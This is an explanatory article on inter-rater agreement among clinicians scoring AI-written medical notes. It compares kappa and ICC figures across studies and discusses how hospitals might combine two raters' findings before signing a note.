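The median kappa for pairs of clinicians was 0.36, with pairs ranging from 0.07 to 0.56, while the ICC for all questions was 0.945. Deschepper attributes the gap to the large number of "yes" answers, which can lower kappa while the ICC stays high. A simpler explanation is that the ICC describes the average rating of all 31 clinicians. If so, the ICC for one clinician is 0.945 ÷ (31 − 30 × 0.945) = 0.36, the same as the median kappa. For the content questions alone, the same calculation reduces the ICC from 0.908 to 0.24, which matches Fleiss' kappa for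 whether the content was acceptable.

Each clinician also gave every summary an overall mark from "very bad" to "very good". The ICC for these marks was 0.776, which corresponds to 0.10 for a single clinician under the same assumption.

Wording can also cause disagreement, as it did in the medication section. The AI's instructions included the phrase "show temporary medication", which clinicians interpreted differently when judging what the summary should contain. In another case, the letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and the summary described it as "unchanged". Some clinicians called this a hallucination because the discharge list had no such entry, but others did not. A manual could settle that case with one sentence on how to score medicines that are dropped from a list without explanation.

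The clinicians were given a manual, a demonstration and a question session before the task. Their records were still inconsistent because many ignored the instructions for marking errors, and Deschepper could not analyse their explanations. The form itself should therefore require evidence for each error before the rater can move on.

### Criteria written for one case

A more tailored approach is to have a clinician write the criteria for each consultation. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) did this for 823 consultations in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*. For each consultation, two clinicians from a group of 20 wrote separate criteria, and an AI model used both sets to score ten AI-written notes. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare the two resulting rankings for each version of Canvas Medical's product. Canvas Medical funded the work.

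The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.38 means that 69% of pairs of notes rank in the same order under both sets of criteria, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This comparison measures whether clinicians want the same things from a note, not whether they notice the same errors, because an AI scorer applied each clinician's criteria and no clinician scored the notes. One clinician might give the most weight to the furosemide dose and another to the follow-up appointment, and the same AI scorer would then rank the notes differently. The AI scorer was very consistent, with a median difference of zero when it rescored a note using the same clinician's criteria.

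Some features of the study probably increased agreement. Every set had to include one criterion for completeness and one for not repeating what was already in the chart, and clinicians could start from prefilled criteria. The researchers also kept only sets that reliably scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite. Even so, the two rankings often differed. A manual that relies on one clinician's list of required facts is open to the same disagreement, so a second clinician should review the list before anyone scores a draft.

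Shah and colleagues attribute the fall in tau to a ceiling effect as the notes improved. The median score rose from about 84% to 95%, and in the last three versions at least a quarter of the scores were 100%. One clinician called the gap between the best and worst notes "a distinction without meaningful difference".

### Judging errors one at a time

Deduction schemes depend on two narrower judgements, whether something is an error and how severe it is. The most relevant evidence on the first comes from another 2026 preprint by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Fox and colleagues report the clinicians' agreement as an AC1 of 0.24.

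An AC1 of 0.24 is low. If the clinicians answered yes or no, two of them would agree on at most 62% of the flags. The rarity of one answer is unlikely to explain the low value, because AC1 tends to be high when the other answer dominates.

The two clinicians who checked separate samples from the census of three scribes accepted nearly every flag, but many of those flags had already passed a strict review. Bergman's clinicians may have judged more doubtful cases. Fox and colleagues take the low AC1 as a sign that no human consensus exists to treat as the truth, so they use their own physician's review only as a rough check.

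The same two clinicians matched the AI model's severity grades on 25 findings (78%). The physician author graded four findings one level higher than the model did, and the independent clinician graded three one level lower. But 77% of all graded findings in the census were critical, so a rater who called every finding critical without reading it would match the model about as often as these clinicians did.

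The opposite leanings are also weak evidence that one clinician is stricter. Four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight, and three do so one time in four. The physician author was not consistently severe either, and called fewer of the 20 omitted facts in the companion paper critical than the models did. A hospital that labelled this rater "strict" after one batch might well find the opposite in the next, so it should consider the kind of error as well as the rater before adjusting any grades.

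### What explains the differences

Converting the ICCs to the figure for one rater removes one source of confusion:

| Study | Raters and summaries | Published ICC | ICC for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, all items | Physicians with live training; quality deliberately varied | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Camathias and colleagues, overall impression | 3 trained specialists, 40 summaries | 0.64 | 0.64, or 0.37 if the published figure is an average |
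| Gao and colleagues, global quality | 15 surgeons, 10 summaries | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Deschepper, global mark | 31 clinicians, 30 summaries | 0.78 | 0.10, if the published figure is an average |

Converting the figures to a single rater reverses the order of some studies. Deschepper's published figure is higher than Camathias's, but Deschepper's single-rater figure is much lower. A hospital can also use the conversion to estimate how many raters it needs. For the average mark to reach an ICC of 0.8, it would need about three raters if one rater's ICC is 0.57, and 36 if it is 0.10.

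The last column can't be used to rank the instruments because they were tested on different kinds of summaries. The PDSQI-9 summaries ranged from good to deliberately bad, while the surgeons' ten summaries all came from one system and described one type of operation. If the surgeons had used PDSQI-9 on those ten, their agreement might have been just as low.

Training could explain part of the difference, since the two studies with the highest figures for a single rater both trained their raters. Neither had an untrained comparison group, so the size of the effect is unknown. The scoring form also affects agreement. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which agreement changed after the researchers reduced a five-point scale to three points.

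In a fair comparison of two scoring instruments, the same clinicians would score the same notes with both, and half the clinicians would start with each. None of these studies did that. A hospital choosing between a rating scale and a deduction scheme could run this test on its own notes, and should compare how often two raters using the same method reach the same decision about a note.

### Is disagreement a fault?

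Lommel and colleagues, who developed the MQM scoring models for translations, call low inter-rater reliability "not a bug, but a feature". In their view, a text only conveys what its author meant, and readers with different backgrounds interpret it differently. Trained linguists disagree about where an error begins and ends, its type and its severity, which the researchers attribute to language itself rather than to poor qualifications. They expect agreement to improve on larger samples.

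Others treat disagreement as something to fix. Deschepper calls for clearer instructions and standard criteria, and Palm and colleagues suggest training raters or adjusting their scores. The researchers who made the UK consultation recordings used in the census proposed checklists in 2022 because, as Fox and colleagues put it, expert evaluators had "disagreed substantially". Lommel and colleagues, on the other side, also say that training and continuous checks improve agreement over time, so the two sides differ over how much disagreement will remain.

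The medical studies partly support both positions. The phrase "temporary medication" caused disagreement that better wording could have prevented. But the PDSQI-9 physicians, who had training and written definitions, were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries when deciding whether the source notes left any room for synthesis. Some questions may be too open-ended for written definitions to produce agreement.

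Lommel and colleagues say that low agreement stops being a serious problem once a sample reaches about 300 words, but they also cite earlier work in which scores were still quite uncertain at 2,000 words and stabilized only above 3,400. Few consultation notes are that long. In the PDSQI-9 test, physicians' scores for thoroughness varied more when the source notes were longer, so extra material can also give raters more to disagree about.

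Averaging scores over more notes reduces only some kinds of disagreement. If one rater overlooks an error in one note and another overlooks a similar error in the next, the differences tend to cancel out, but they don't if one rater is consistently stricter. In the earlier example of three raters and four notes, two raters typically differed by 1.9 points on a single note. Averaging over 100 notes would reduce this only to 1.4 points, because almost all of the remaining difference comes from strictness. A hospital comparing two scribes can remove most of the effect of strictness by having the same raters score both.

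### Deciding about one document

A larger sample doesn't help the doctor of the woman with heart failure decide whether to sign this note with this dose in it. If Lommel and colleagues are right, one rater's score for a single short document is too uncertain to settle that decision. They report that the American Translators Association handles this problem in its certification exam by having two reviewers assess each one-page translation. If the other side is right, disagreement between raters points to a vague rule or a missed error. Fixing the rule will help with later notes, but someone still has to decide whether to sign this one.

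Identifying a wrong dose requires little interpretation. If one rater writes "20 mg; doctor said 40 mg", the recording will show who is right. But critical errors can still get through, depending on how the hospital combines the two raters' findings. Suppose each rater has a 70% chance of noticing a critical error, and that they miss errors independently. At least one of them will notice it 91% of the time, but both will do so only 49% of the time. If the note fails only when both raters find the error unaided, about half of the critical errors will get through. In practice, raters tend to miss the same errors, so the 91% figure is optimistic.

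One rater's report of a critical error should be enough to hold the note until the second rater has checked the flagged entry against the source.

Checking the recording again won't settle other disputes, such as whether "Peptic ulcer disease" is a fair conclusion from what the doctor said. Bergman's clinicians agreed so little about flagged errors that a second opinion may depend heavily on who gives it. For a single note, the hospital can ask the doctor who saw the patient to reword the sentence, without resolving the dispute. This takes a minute, which is little effort compared with the harm a wrong diagnosis could do.

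When two raters agree on an error but one grades it critical and the other moderate, the higher grade should decide whether to hold the note, because a needless delay does less harm than a dangerous note in the record. An adjudicator should settle the grade used in the product's results, because always using the higher one would inflate the number of critical errors.
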